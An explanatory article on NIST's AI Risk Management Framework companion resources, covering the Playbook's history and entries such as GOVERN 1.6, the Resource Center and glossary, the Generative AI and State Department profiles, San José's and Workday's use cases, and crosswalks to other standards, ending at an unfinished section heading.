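# The companion resources to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: Playbook, Roadmap, crosswalks, profiles and Resource Center

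## The framework and its Playbook, 2020 to March 2023

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and several companion resources: a Playbook of suggested actions, a Roadmap of further work, crosswalks that compare the framework with other standards, profiles that adapt it to particular uses, and a website called the Resource Center. NIST wrote the Playbook and the Roadmap, but outside bodies wrote some of the other resources. For example, the standards committee INCITS provided a crosswalk that appears in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*.

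### The framework

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a set of slides from an October 2022 workshop, gives the agency's mission as promoting US innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST advises on AI but does not regulate it.

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) describes as part of the defence authorisation law for 2021. NIST began with a public request for information in July 2021. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a concept paper that December, drafts in March and August 2022, and workshops during the process. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. It reported that by then more than 240 organisations had submitted about 400 sets of formal comments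 on the drafts.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own within the law that applies to it, so two organisations could follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

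The practical part of the document is its core, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. Map establishes what a particular system is for, who uses it and whom it could affect. Measure analyses and tracks the risks identified by mapping, and Manage covers the response to them. Each function is divided into categories, which contain 72 subcategories in total.

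Each subcategory describes an outcome as if the organisation had already achieved it. GOVERN 1 covers policies and procedures for AI risk, and one of its seven subcategories, GOVERN 1.6, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first and then turn to Map, after which they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with a system. Measure and Manage come next. But an organisation may take the functions in another order or select only some of the subcategories.

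NIST wrote the Playbook because the core does not explain how to achieve these outcomes. In slides by Jesse Dunietz, NIST calls it a "more detailed how-to for achieving the outcomes".

### Who led the work

The AI program of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) led work on the framework, according to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Elham Tabassi was ITL's chief of staff. According to a biography NIST issued for the second workshop, in March 2022, she also led its Trustworthy and Responsible AI program and had spent two decades working on machine learning and computer vision with uses in biometrics. The law firm Wiley introduced her on its podcast episode *AI Risk Management* (2023) as the leader of NIST's efforts to create the framework. NIST's publication record lists the finished document under her name alone, as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence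 Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*.

Reva Schwartz's name recurs in accounts of the Playbook. Washington Technology's *NIST to Release New Playbook for AI Best Practices* (2022) identified her as a research scientist and principal AI investigator at NIST when she explained the Playbook to the press in August 2022. The interviewer in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) called her the Playbook's "chief architect", by which time she had co-founded a company, Civitaas. She did not dispute the description in her answer, which is some evidence for it, though less than a NIST document would be. Other colleagues appear in smaller roles in NIST's (2022) programme for the third workshop, where Tabassi gives the update on the framework and Mark Latonero of NIST moderates a panel on how it fits with other approaches to AI risk.

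### From partial draft to complete version

In its first draft of the framework in March 2022, NIST (2022) announced a "Practice Guide" that would help people use it. The Playbook, which appeared five months later, looks like the same project under a new name.

NIST released that first Playbook with the framework's second draft on 18 August 2022. It covered only two of the framework's four functions, Govern and Map. A spokesperson told FedScoop that NIST was still working on the other two (*NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, 2022). NIST temporarily posted the text on GitHub Pages, a hosting service for software projects. In the second draft's notes to reviewers, NIST asked whether the Playbook was useful alongside the framework, whether organisations of different sizes could act on it, and how to present it better (*AI Risk Management Framework*,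 2022). Comments were due by 29 September.

In the Washington Technology interview, Schwartz distinguished statistical bias, which sits in data and algorithms, from human bias and from systemic bias, which comes from the way an organisation operates. She argued that programmers tend to watch for statistical bias, but that removing all of it would still leave harmful effects, because a skewed business process can override the decisions of the people inside it. This is why the Playbook covers who is responsible for what and whether staff can raise objections. She said the aim was for organisations to spell out what they had left implicit about themselves. NIST would offer a "laundry list" of practices and never tell anyone that something absolutely had to be done one way.

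In *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and Jessica Newman, answered NIST's questions one by one. They found the Playbook useful and expected organisations of various sizes to be able to act on it, though nobody had yet had time to try. They asked for a single PDF because the text was spread over so many web pages that it was hard to download or review as one document. They also suggested that MAP 1.1, the subcategory on a system's purposes, should prompt users to ask what perverse behaviour an AI system's stated objective could reward. For example, a recommendation algorithm built to maximise engagement might learn to serve extremist content.

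The version history, NIST's *Playbook Audit Log*, records that NIST added downloadable PDFs of the Govern and Map material and a search function in October 2022. In January 2023, NIST revised the Govern and Map entries to reflect feedback from before October and added the first Measure and Manage entries, so all four functions now had text. In its bulletin of 26 January, NIST described the Playbook as released "for public comment" and promised an updated version in the spring that would incorporate comments received through February.

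That version appeared on 30 March 2023, and NIST called it the first complete one. Readers could now filter the suggestions by function, topic and the role of the "AI actor", meaning any person or organisation with an active part in building or running an AI system. It went online with the Resource Center, the website that has hosted the Playbook since.

By a count of the changes in the log, NIST altered 27 of the 72 entries in March. Nineteen got new or adapted suggested actions, ten of them in Govern, and eight got new references. One of those eight, GOVERN 1.2, now lists a 2023 paper by Newman, one of the Berkeley respondents, so a commenter probably prompted the addition. NIST did not change GOVERN 1.6 in March, so its text dates from January.

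### One entry worked through

Every Playbook entry gives the outcome it serves, followed by the same four parts. "About" explains the subject. "Suggested Actions" lists things an organisation could do. "Transparency and Documentation" lists questions the organisation could answer in writing and points to other guidance on documentation. "References" is a reading list.

GOVERN 1.6 is a concrete example. Under this outcome, an organisation has a mechanism for keeping an inventory of its AI systems and resources it according to the organisation's risk priorities. The entry, in NIST's *Govern* pages, defines an inventory as an organised database of artifacts relating to an AI system or model. The database might hold system documentation, incident response plans, data dictionaries, links to source code, and the names and contact details of the people involved. Staff can use it to quickly answer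 questions about a single model, such as when it was last refreshed, or about the whole organisation, such as how many models are in use and how many people they affect. According to the entry, a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one because it can't be used to answer questions about the whole organisation.

The four suggested actions that follow are to establish policies on how to create and maintain the inventory, which person or team is responsible for it, which systems it includes, and what it records about each one. NIST does state a preference on scope, which is to include all systems, or at least the high-risk ones and those in high-stakes settings.

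Suppose a regional bank has a credit-scoring model it built itself, a fraud filter it bought and a chatbot for customers. (The bank is an invented example.) It would write a short policy creating the inventory and name its model-risk team as keeper. It would then decide on scope. If it followed NIST's preference all three systems would go in, including the bought one, since a suggested action under GOVERN 1.2 is to make sure that AI policies cover third-party systems. If it could manage only the minimum, the credit model would have to be there, because it affects who gets a loan. The record for that model might then hold:

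- the person who owns it and how to reach them;
- the date of the last refresh and a link to the source code;
- a data dictionary, explaining each field the model uses;
- the plan for what staff do if it fails;
- its risk level, and when someone next checks it.

GOVERN 1.3 of the Playbook describes the usual method for setting the risk level on that list, which is to score risk as risk ≈ impact × likelihood and place it on a scale that may be as simple as red, amber and green. The date of the next check answers one of the three documentation questions in GOVERN 1.6, which is how often the organisation should verify that a system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable. The other two questions are who documents and maintains the inventory, and what processes exist for handling data from collection to dissemination.

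The GOVERN 1.6 entry describes inventories as a common element of traditional model risk management. Its further reading includes the "Model Inventory" part of a handbook by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. Four of the first six Govern entries cite guidance from US bank supervisors, who were concerned with model risk well before NIST took up AI. Little here would be new to a bank, though more might be new to a hospital or a city government.

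The entry also offers only limited "how-to" guidance, with no template, no list of required fields and no test for what counts as high risk. The suggested actions do not cover budget or staff numbers, although the outcome calls for a mechanism with resources to match the organisation's priorities. The bank in the example would have had to make most of the real decisions itself. NIST intended this, as it wanted the suggestions to be specific but not so granular that the Playbook became prescriptive. An inventory policy gives people a reason to talk across departments but cannot replace those conversations. Looking back in *Beyond the Benchmark*, Schwartz described such conversations, along with mapping workflows and finding out who hands what to whom, as the "old school" work of getting from adopting a framework to reducing risk.

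### The rules, and whether NIST kept them

NIST's *Playbook FAQ* says that the Playbook is neither a checklist nor an ordered list of steps, and that NIST doesn't expect anyone to work through all of it. Anyone may reuse portions to make internal resources or technical guidance. The Playbook's reading lists are a sample of the literature.

NIST deliberately repeated material between categories so that each would stand alone, and a reader interested only in GOVERN 2 or MAP 1 would not need to look elsewhere. The repetition makes the text longer. For example, a question under GOVERN 1.5 about whether the organisation has a system for managing the risks of deploying an AI product appears again in the pages on Manage.

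Outsiders may propose resources for inclusion if the resources are publicly available on the internet. Companies' resources must be free, but nonprofits may charge for theirs. The references under GOVERN 1.6 include an open-source tool from the company VertaAI and a standard from the nonprofit engineering body IEEE. Inclusion does not imply endorsement. The Berkeley group had also asked NIST to give contributors feedback so that they could revise and resubmit, but the FAQ contains no such procedure.

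In the FAQ, NIST invites comments on the Playbook at any time and commits to reviewing and integrating them twice a year. NIST repeated this in the framework, adding that it planned to update the Playbook "frequently". The Playbook was supposed to change faster than the framework, which would be updated from time to time, and it would never have a final version.

For the first seven months, NIST updated the Playbook more often than the twice a year it had promised. The *Playbook Audit Log* lists one more update after March 2023. In August of that year, NIST added search tags, new formatting, a section for crosswalks and a PDF of the whole Playbook, which the Berkeley group had wanted. None of this changed the advice in the Playbook's entries. As of July 2026, the August 2023 update was still the latest in the log. At two rounds a year, there should have been about six by then.

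Other evidence suggests that NIST did not edit entries without logging the changes. The resource list in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), a web page last updated in February 2025, still dated the complete Playbook to 30 March 2023 in a copy saved in June 2026. No reference in the entries for GOVERN 1.1 to 1.6 is dated later than 2023. The Playbook also contains small flaws that a regular review would probably have caught. GOVERN 1.1 has two pairs of almost identical documentation questions. In one pair, one question asks about "minimum requirements" in law and the other about "applicable requirements". The log shows that NIST changed the questions in that entry in March 2023, so an editor most likely added the new wording and forgot to remove the old. The Playbook also words the outcomes of GOVERN 1.2 and 1.3 slightly differently from the published framework, omitting "practices"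 from both.

NIST wrote new suggested actions for generative AI in this period, but it published them in a separate profile in July 2024 and left the Playbook unchanged.

The pages around the entries were more visibly out of date. The FAQ describes the framework as "currently in draft" and due for publication in January 2023, which was accurate in the autumn of 2022. NIST's online copies from May 2024 and August 2026 still contained those words, the latter more than three and a half years after the framework was published. A newcomer who began with the FAQ would have thought the framework was still a draft, though this is little evidence about the quality of the advice in the entries.

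NIST has also described its commitment to update the Playbook in two ways. On one Playbook page, updated in February 2025, NIST (2022) says only that it will revise the text in response to public comment "as needed". On 31 August 2026, the Playbook's landing page still advertised updates "approximately twice per year", directly below a notice that Playbook updates would have to wait until NIST had revised the framework.

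## The Resource Center, profiles and reported use, March 2023 to 2024

NIST announced the Resource Center at the White House's Summit for Democracy, held the week the site launched. In its launch notice, NIST called the site a "one-stop-shop" for guidance, technical documents and toolkits. The notice listed the Playbook with its new filters, a tracker of AI standards around the world, a hub of metrics for testing AI systems, and a beta version of a glossary. NIST also planned to store its own technical papers there, along with outside work it had funded.

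### What NIST promised and what it built

The standards tracker and the metrics hub probably weren't part of the site at launch, at least in finished form, although the launch notice described them as if they were. NIST's *About the Center*, a page written for the first release, lists a standards hub and a metrics hub among the enhancements expected "in the coming months". Six months later the metrics hub was still "coming soon", according to FedTech's *NIST's Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023), an interview with Reva Schwartz.

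A separate design team helped Schwartz's team put new material on the website in context and make it easy to find. She called the Resource Center a community effort, unlike NIST's official web page on the framework. For example, NIST made a 210-page PDF of the Playbook because several users had asked for one.

By 2026, NIST had delivered some of what it announced in 2023:

| Announced in 2023 | State in 2026 |
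|---|---|
| Standards tracker | Absent from the site's menu |
| Metrics hub | Open, as the AI Metrology Center |
| Final glossary | Still a beta spreadsheet |
| Use cases | Open, with an invitation to submit more |
| Content tailored to each visitor's role | Still described in the future tense |

The "About" page was still online in 2026 with its promise for "the coming months". It listed a metrics hub as planned, although the site's menu already included one. NIST had also dropped "Trustworthy and Responsible" from the site's name on the home page, which now featured testing and technical reports most prominently.

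The Metrology Center is a catalogue of metrics and test methods. Each entry has a short definition, references, and labels for the stage of a system's life and the quality it helps to assess, such as safety or fairness. One entry is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people labelling the same data agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the reviewers agree on 80% of a chatbot's answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. A low kappa would be a reason not to use their labels to grade the chatbot.

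Anyone can propose an entry through a public review on GitHub. A proposal takes about half an hour to prepare and requires no coding. NIST doesn't endorse the methods it lists.

### The glossary

People in different fields use words such as "bias" and "risk" differently, and the glossary collects their definitions without choosing between them. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the glossary was made. Two of the four authors worked at NIST and two at the firm BNH.AI. They began in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May, and had a list of about 500 by the autumn. Each term could have up to five definitions, plus a legal one. The authors preferred standards, NIST publications and peer-reviewed work, but also drew on journalism and dictionaries. Where they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of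 a similar one.

At publication in March 2023, the glossary had 511 terms with at least one definition, 218 of which had two or more. FedTech reported more than 800 terms that September. The glossary may have grown, or the later figure may be a count of definitions, of which there were already at least 729 in March.

The document's chapter on visualising how the terms relate to one another contains only the word "Forthcoming". In 2026, NIST was still promising a final release "at a later date" on its *Glossary* page.

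Other organisations still used the beta, a plain spreadsheet with citations. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology took the definitions in its AI glossary from NIST's unless it noted otherwise. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, also drew many of its AI definitions from NIST's glossary, but altered some, for instance by removing wording specific to the US government.

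### Profiles and use cases

A profile adapts the framework's outcomes to a particular setting. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of the framework, gives a hiring profile and a fair housing profile as examples. An organisation can also write a current profile, which records how it manages AI risk today, and a target profile, which records the outcomes it needs to reach. Comparing the two shows where it should spend money and staff time. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as the use of large language models or the purchase of software. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these profiles.

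A use case is one organisation's account of how it used the framework. Schwartz told FedTech that profiles are "much broader" and that a use case's content would depend on what the contributor wanted to provide. A hospital might consult a profile for advice on its own systems and read another hospital's use case to learn how the work went there.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published its profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. In June 2023, NIST had announced a public working group whose first task was to gather input for such a profile. That October, President Biden's executive order 14110 told NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, and NIST used the group's work to help meet the order. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, explained the need for separate guidance in NIST's *Department of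 Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, saying that generative AI's risks were "significantly different from those we see with traditional software".

NIST's publication record lists eight authors for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), including Tabassi and Dunietz from the framework's team and Patrick Hall, who had worked on the glossary. According to CIO Dive, the working group had 2,500 members, and the April 2024 draft offered 400 ways to manage risks. The final version has, by count, 212 suggested actions under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories, so NIST cut the list by almost half in three months.

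The actions address twelve risks. In a footnote to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the profile itself, NIST suggests one way of grouping them:

- **Malfunction:** confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenization, meaning output that is too uniform; and value chain problems, such as components of unknown origin.
- **Misuse:** information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; weaker information security; disinformation and other threats to information integrity; obscene or abusive content; and poor "human-AI configuration", such as relying on a system too much.
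- **Effects on society:** environmental impacts and breaches of intellectual property.

The twelfth risk, data privacy, belongs to all three groups. NIST limited the list to risks that had some empirical evidence behind them in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

One risk is confabulation, which most people call hallucination: false content presented confidently. NIST describes it as a natural result of how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, and the most likely continuation isn't always true. Confabulation becomes dangerous when someone believes the output and acts on it. For example, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

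NIST tagged 18 of the 212 actions with this risk. Each action has a code, so GV-1.3-002 is the second action under GOVERN 1.3. A hospital that wanted to buy a tool for summarising records might use six of them as follows:

1. Set a minimum level of performance that the tool must reach before anyone approves it (GV-1.3-002).
2. Test it systematically, without generalising from a few good examples (MS-2.5-001), and check any sources it cites (MS-2.5-003).
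3. Watch it in real use, where faults may appear that controlled tests missed (MS-4.2-002).
4. After launch, keep monitoring for confabulation (MG-4.1-002) and record errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002).

The hospital would have to choose the minimum in step 1 itself, because NIST gives no figure. It might also be unable to carry out some of the 18 actions. In MS-2.9-001, for example, NIST suggests methods such as gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the output. That method requires access to the model's internals, which a buyer often lacks. NIST warns that an action meant for developers may not suit the organisations that deploy their systems, but each organisation has to work out which actions apply to it.

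The tags aren't fully reliable either. Under MAP 2.3, NIST recommends fact-checking a system's output, an obvious remedy for confabulation, but it tagged that action only with "information integrity", so a hospital that searched for "confabulation" would miss it.

The balance of the advice also reflects the working group's focus on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance, which means tracking where digital content came from and how it has changed. Provenance therefore appears in some unlikely places. For example, the first suggested action under MEASURE 2.2, which covers evaluations involving human subjects, is to manage statistical bias in content provenance.

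NIST intended the profile as an addition to the Playbook. For the AI inventory in GOVERN 1.6, the profile suggests recording which foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on) a system uses, the model's version, the problems users have reported, and who oversees the system. The bank from the earlier example would add these details to its chatbot's record, but it would still need the Playbook's advice on who keeps the inventory and what belongs in it.

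NIST said that future revisions would add risks and actions, but in April 2026 its publication record still listed the July 2024 version. Some of that text is now dated. For example, NIST cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. That finding covers models from 2023 and early 2024 and doesn't establish what later ones can do.

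### A profile from the State Department

The executive order that required NIST's profile also led to one from the US State Department. Castro, in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*, wrote that the order directed the department to develop guidance on AI's risks to human rights. The department released its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) on 25 July 2024, a day before NIST released its profile.

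The department wanted to give engineers and human rights specialists a common language. In its profile, it first argues that human rights are a sound basis for managing AI risk, then lists in a table what can go wrong at each stage of a system's life. For example, a developer might train a model on data that underrepresents some groups, which could lead to wrongful arrests or the denial of welfare benefits. The department then makes recommendations under each of the framework's four functions, many with a reference to a subcategory. Under GOVERN 1.7, which covers retiring AI systems, it recommends a procedure for when feedback shows that a system is unacceptably affecting people's rights or safety.

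NIST's profile bases its priorities on a list of technical and social risks, while the State Department bases its own on international agreements, including the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. The framework lacks an outside standard for judging harm, since NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. A company could get one by accepting the department's approach, though the guidance isn't binding.

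While the State Department was still preparing the profile, Castro argued that it should stress the downsides of not using AI where it could help. The finished text mentions benefits, such as better detection of abuses, but its main table lists only harms. Wells (2024), in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, thought the profile read as if the US did not want to lead on AI and human rights.

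The US State Department still had the profile on its main website on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration. By September 2025 it was in the department's archive of material from 2021 to 2025, under a notice that the department does not update archived content. The profile is still available, but the department no longer presents it as current guidance.

### San José grades itself

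The Resource Center's use cases offer some evidence of what happened when organisations tried the framework. The most detailed is from the City of San José in California, which has about 970,000 residents. The city already reviewed all technology purchases, assessed the impact of riskier proposals and published a register of the algorithms it had approved. It used the framework to check this AI review process for gaps.

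City staff graded their work against all 72 subcategories on a scale of 1 to 4. A 1 meant the city had taken no action yet, a 2 meant work was at an early stage, a 3 meant a practice was fully established, and a 4 meant it was established and constantly improving. The averages were 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, 2.8 for Map and 1.7 for Measure.

No function averaged a 3, so by its own scoring San José had room to improve in all four. The city explained the low score for Measure partly by noting that many of the function's subcategories concern the technical development of models, whereas it buys most of its AI. The scale had no grade for "not applicable", so the 1.7 average may partly reflect work that belonged to the city's suppliers, though the average alone doesn't show how much.

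The review identified four gaps:

- a formal citywide AI policy, setting out principles, responsibilities and support from senior leaders;
- education for staff, both on AI in general and on the city's own rules;
- formal ways for the people who use a system to give feedback;
- thorough procedures for evaluating systems in use, including stress tests, checks for drift (a change in performance over time), records of errors and rules for retiring a system.

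The city planned to draft the policy, train analysts and mid-level staff, make more use of feedback channels such as its form for reporting generative AI use, and look for an outside partner to improve its evaluations. It would also work out whether any of this needed money in the 2024–25 budget. These specific results suggest the exercise was useful even to a city that already had a programme.

But San José also told NIST that the process was "overly tedious and time-consuming". Staff found many subcategories so similar that their grades and comments were almost the same, and the city asked for a shorter list for day-to-day use. It considered MAP 2.3 and MAP 5.1 too vague and wordy, and thought only a very mature programme could fulfil them.

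The city's examples are weaker than its general complaint. It said the difference between MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 was too subtle, but the first is about choosing metrics for the most significant risks and the second is about evaluations that involve human subjects. It also described MAP 5.1 as a long list of technical mechanisms and tests, but that subcategory is about how likely and how large each impact is, and it lists the kinds of evidence to consult. If experienced staff misread these outcomes, that is a reason to write them more clearly.

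NIST's answer to the complaint is that users don't have to do everything. San José acknowledged this and said it had reviewed every subcategory for completeness, so some of the tedium was its own choice. Still, a first-time user can't know which subcategories to skip without reading them all. A profile for cities that buy their AI could have spared San José much of that sorting. NIST's Generative AI Profile would have been only a partial substitute, because it omits 23 subcategories but adds 212 actions for the rest.

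The city graded itself against the framework and commented on its text. It did not mention using the Playbook, so its account provides no evidence about whether the Playbook's suggestions help. They might have made the outcomes easier to understand, but they would have added a lot of reading.

### Workday's account

Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* is a shorter and more favourable use case. Workday sells software for finance and human resources to more than 10,000 organisations. It compared its existing controls with the framework's categories and subcategories, and identified areas to refine. It then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI, set up an advisory board of senior executives, separated the reporting lines of developers from those of the staff who oversee AI, and created a questionnaire for assessing AI tools from other suppliers.

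Workday published no grades and named no specific failings. It had taken part in every stage of the framework's development, and it said it uses the framework to show customers how rigorous its approach is, so it had a commercial reason to describe the work as a success. San José had less to gain from reporting a 1.7, so its account is more credible.

Both accounts are self-reports. Schwartz indicated to FedTech that NIST would review submissions before posting them, but NIST's *Use Cases* states that the agency does not validate or endorse any organisation or its approach. The accounts describe changes to policies and procedures, and neither measures whether the AI systems caused less harm afterwards.

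## Crosswalks to other standards, January 2023 to August 2025

A crosswalk is usually a table that lists parts of the AI RMF beside the related parts of another document, so that someone who knows one can find the related material in the other. This could save reading for the many organisations that use the AI RMF and also have to follow another standard or framework. A software company, for example, might want a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 while selling in Singapore, where the government has its own testing framework.

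### The rules and the list

NIST lists a crosswalk only if it maps the framework to a resource that anyone can use online for free, reflects the framework's contents accurately, and contains no advertising for a product or service. NIST staff check every submission against these conditions before posting it. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document covers everything in the other.

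The accuracy condition covers only how a crosswalk represents the AI RMF, so a crosswalk could misdescribe the other document and still meet NIST's written conditions. NIST also seems to apply the first condition loosely, because its list includes crosswalks to five ISO/IEC standards that ISO sells, and readers have to buy a standard to check its crosswalk.

NIST supplied three of the twelve entries, and Microsoft and six other bodies supplied the rest. BSA is a trade association of software companies, and INCITS is a US committee for information technology standards. CLTC is the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. IMDA is the Singapore government's agency for telecoms, media and digital industry. The Japanese government set up its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024 (Japan AISI, 2025). TTA is South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association,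 which also tests and certifies AI systems.

| Document compared with the AI RMF | Date in NIST's list | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, EU and two US government texts | 26 January 2023 | NIST |
| ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (superseded) | 26 January 2023 | NIST |
| BSA Framework to Build Trust in AI | 12 April 2023 | BSA |
| Singapore's AI Verify | 10 October 2023 | NIST |
| Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | 7 December 2023 | CLTC |
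| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | 11 April 2024 | INCITS |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (two crosswalks) | 29 April and 17 September 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | 23 December 2024 | TTA |
| AI Verify, with the Generative AI Profile | 28 May 2025 | IMDA |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 14 August 2025 | INCITS |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised) | 14 August 2025 | INCITS |
| ISO/IEC 42001, final draft | No date | Microsoft |

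Some providers were comparing NIST's framework with their own work, which gave them a reason to find matches. BSA, for example, filed its crosswalk among its position papers, and BSA's *Managing AI Risks* (2023) presents the crosswalk as showing "significant common ground" between BSA's 2021 framework and NIST's.

### One row across four texts

The AI RMF names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". In NIST's *Crosswalk*, the agency set each of them beside terms from four other texts: the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which is a set of principles agreed between governments; the EU AI Act, then still a proposal; Executive Order 13960, on the use of AI by US federal agencies; and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper from 2022. In paraphrase, the row for privacy reads:

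| AI RMF | OECD | EU AI Act (proposed) | Order 13960 | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy, and respecting it along with human rights | Measures that preserve privacy | Obeying the law and respecting national values | Privacy, including that of data |

The entry for the executive order is much broader than the others. NIST chose this principle because it directs agencies to obey all applicable laws, including privacy laws, and used it again in the row for fairness. An agency could follow it without protecting privacy any further than the law already required, whereas the entry for the AI Act, "privacy-preserving measures", suggests specific techniques. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to where each text deals with privacy, but a poor guide to how much protection each one calls for.

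At least three of the four texts have changed in status or content since January 2023. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. *A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the European Commission's description of the Act as a "comprehensive legal framework". The OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024. The Blueprint, which never had legal force, came off the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025.

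The crosswalk is out of date. NIST (2023) welcomes comments on its crosswalks at any time, but this one still has "Draft for Comment" at the top of each page, and in June 2026 NIST's list still referred to the "Proposed EU AI Act".

### The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

ISO/IEC 42001 is a different kind of document from the AI RMF. In webinar slides, NIST (2026) distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies write from standards in ISO's sense, which a recognised body approves by consensus. Organisations can also get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. Saxton reports that in January 2026 the accreditation service UKAS granted the certification firm BSI its first accreditation to issue these certificates.

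Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, uses the final draft of the standard. It gives at least one clause for every one of the framework's 72 subcategories. Some have many: GOVERN 4.3, on testing, incidents and sharing information, has nine. Four have only one, including these two:

| AI RMF subcategory | Clause in the final draft |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7: procedures for retiring AI systems safely | B.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring |
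| MAP 1.5: the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances | 6.1.1 Objective |

The first match looks weak. Monitoring can show that a system should be retired, but retiring it safely involves other work, such as deciding what happens to its data and finding out which other systems depend on it. The bank from the earlier example could monitor its fraud filter every day and still have no plan for switching it off.

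The second is better than it looks, because clause 6.1.1 of the published standard requires an organisation to set criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, which is close to MAP 1.5. Someone with only the crosswalk couldn't know this, since Microsoft gives the clause's heading here as "Objective" and in other rows as "General", and neither suggests risk tolerance.

Microsoft mislabels other clauses in the table. It calls B.2.2 "Customers" beside MAP 1.4, but elsewhere the table labels B.2.2 "AI policy" and lists the clause on customers as B.10.4. Microsoft also gives B.3.2 the heading of a clause on management reviews beside GOVERN 3.2. The errors are small, but the table gives only a clause number and heading for each match, so a wrong heading can send a reader to the wrong clause.

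### What a match proves

A row in one of these tables usually shows only that someone thought two passages were related. The passages might contain the same guidance, one might cover part of the other, or they might only deal with the same subject.

NIST has a more exact method. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe how to map NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications to other documents. NIST published the method as report IR 8477 in February 2024, after five of the dated AI crosswalks had already appeared, and it does not require AI crosswalks to follow it. The method has four predefined styles, and a mapper can propose a custom one if none of them fits:

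| Style | What the mapper records about two passages |
|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Only that they are related |
| Supportive | One supports the other, or they are identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated |
| Set theory | One is a subset or superset of the other, or they are equal, intersect or have no relationship |
| Structural | One is the parent of the other in a hierarchy |

A mapper who uses the supportive style can add whether the supporting passage is an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that has to come first. The set theory style requires a reason for each judgement, which can be the passages' wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two passages that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The passages only intersect when judged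 by wording, but they are equal when judged by meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

These distinctions matter to anyone who hopes to reuse compliance work. If a clause covers everything a subcategory asks for, an organisation that fully meets the clause has also achieved the subcategory. If the two only partly overlap, some of the subcategory remains to be done, and the mapping doesn't show how much. Microsoft's crosswalk has no relationship types, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't use it to determine whether it has achieved GOVERN 1.7. The company would have to read both texts and check its own procedures for retiring systems. A company that follows the AI RMF, meanwhile, still has to pass an audit to get the certificate.

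Scarfone and colleagues do see uses for a plain crosswalk. It can point people to more information, suit a mapper with few resources, or serve as a first draft of a more detailed mapping. They advise mappers to write down who the mapping is for and why, because a plain crosswalk gives readers no other context. Microsoft's crosswalk does not include this explanation.

The framework's wording allows a typed mapping. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the AI RMF to an outside catalogue of controls this way. It classes GOVERN 1 as a subset of one control, with a strength of 10, and as intersecting with another, with a strength of 8. These ratings are one organisation's judgement, but readers can see them and disagree.

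### Korea, Japan and Singapore

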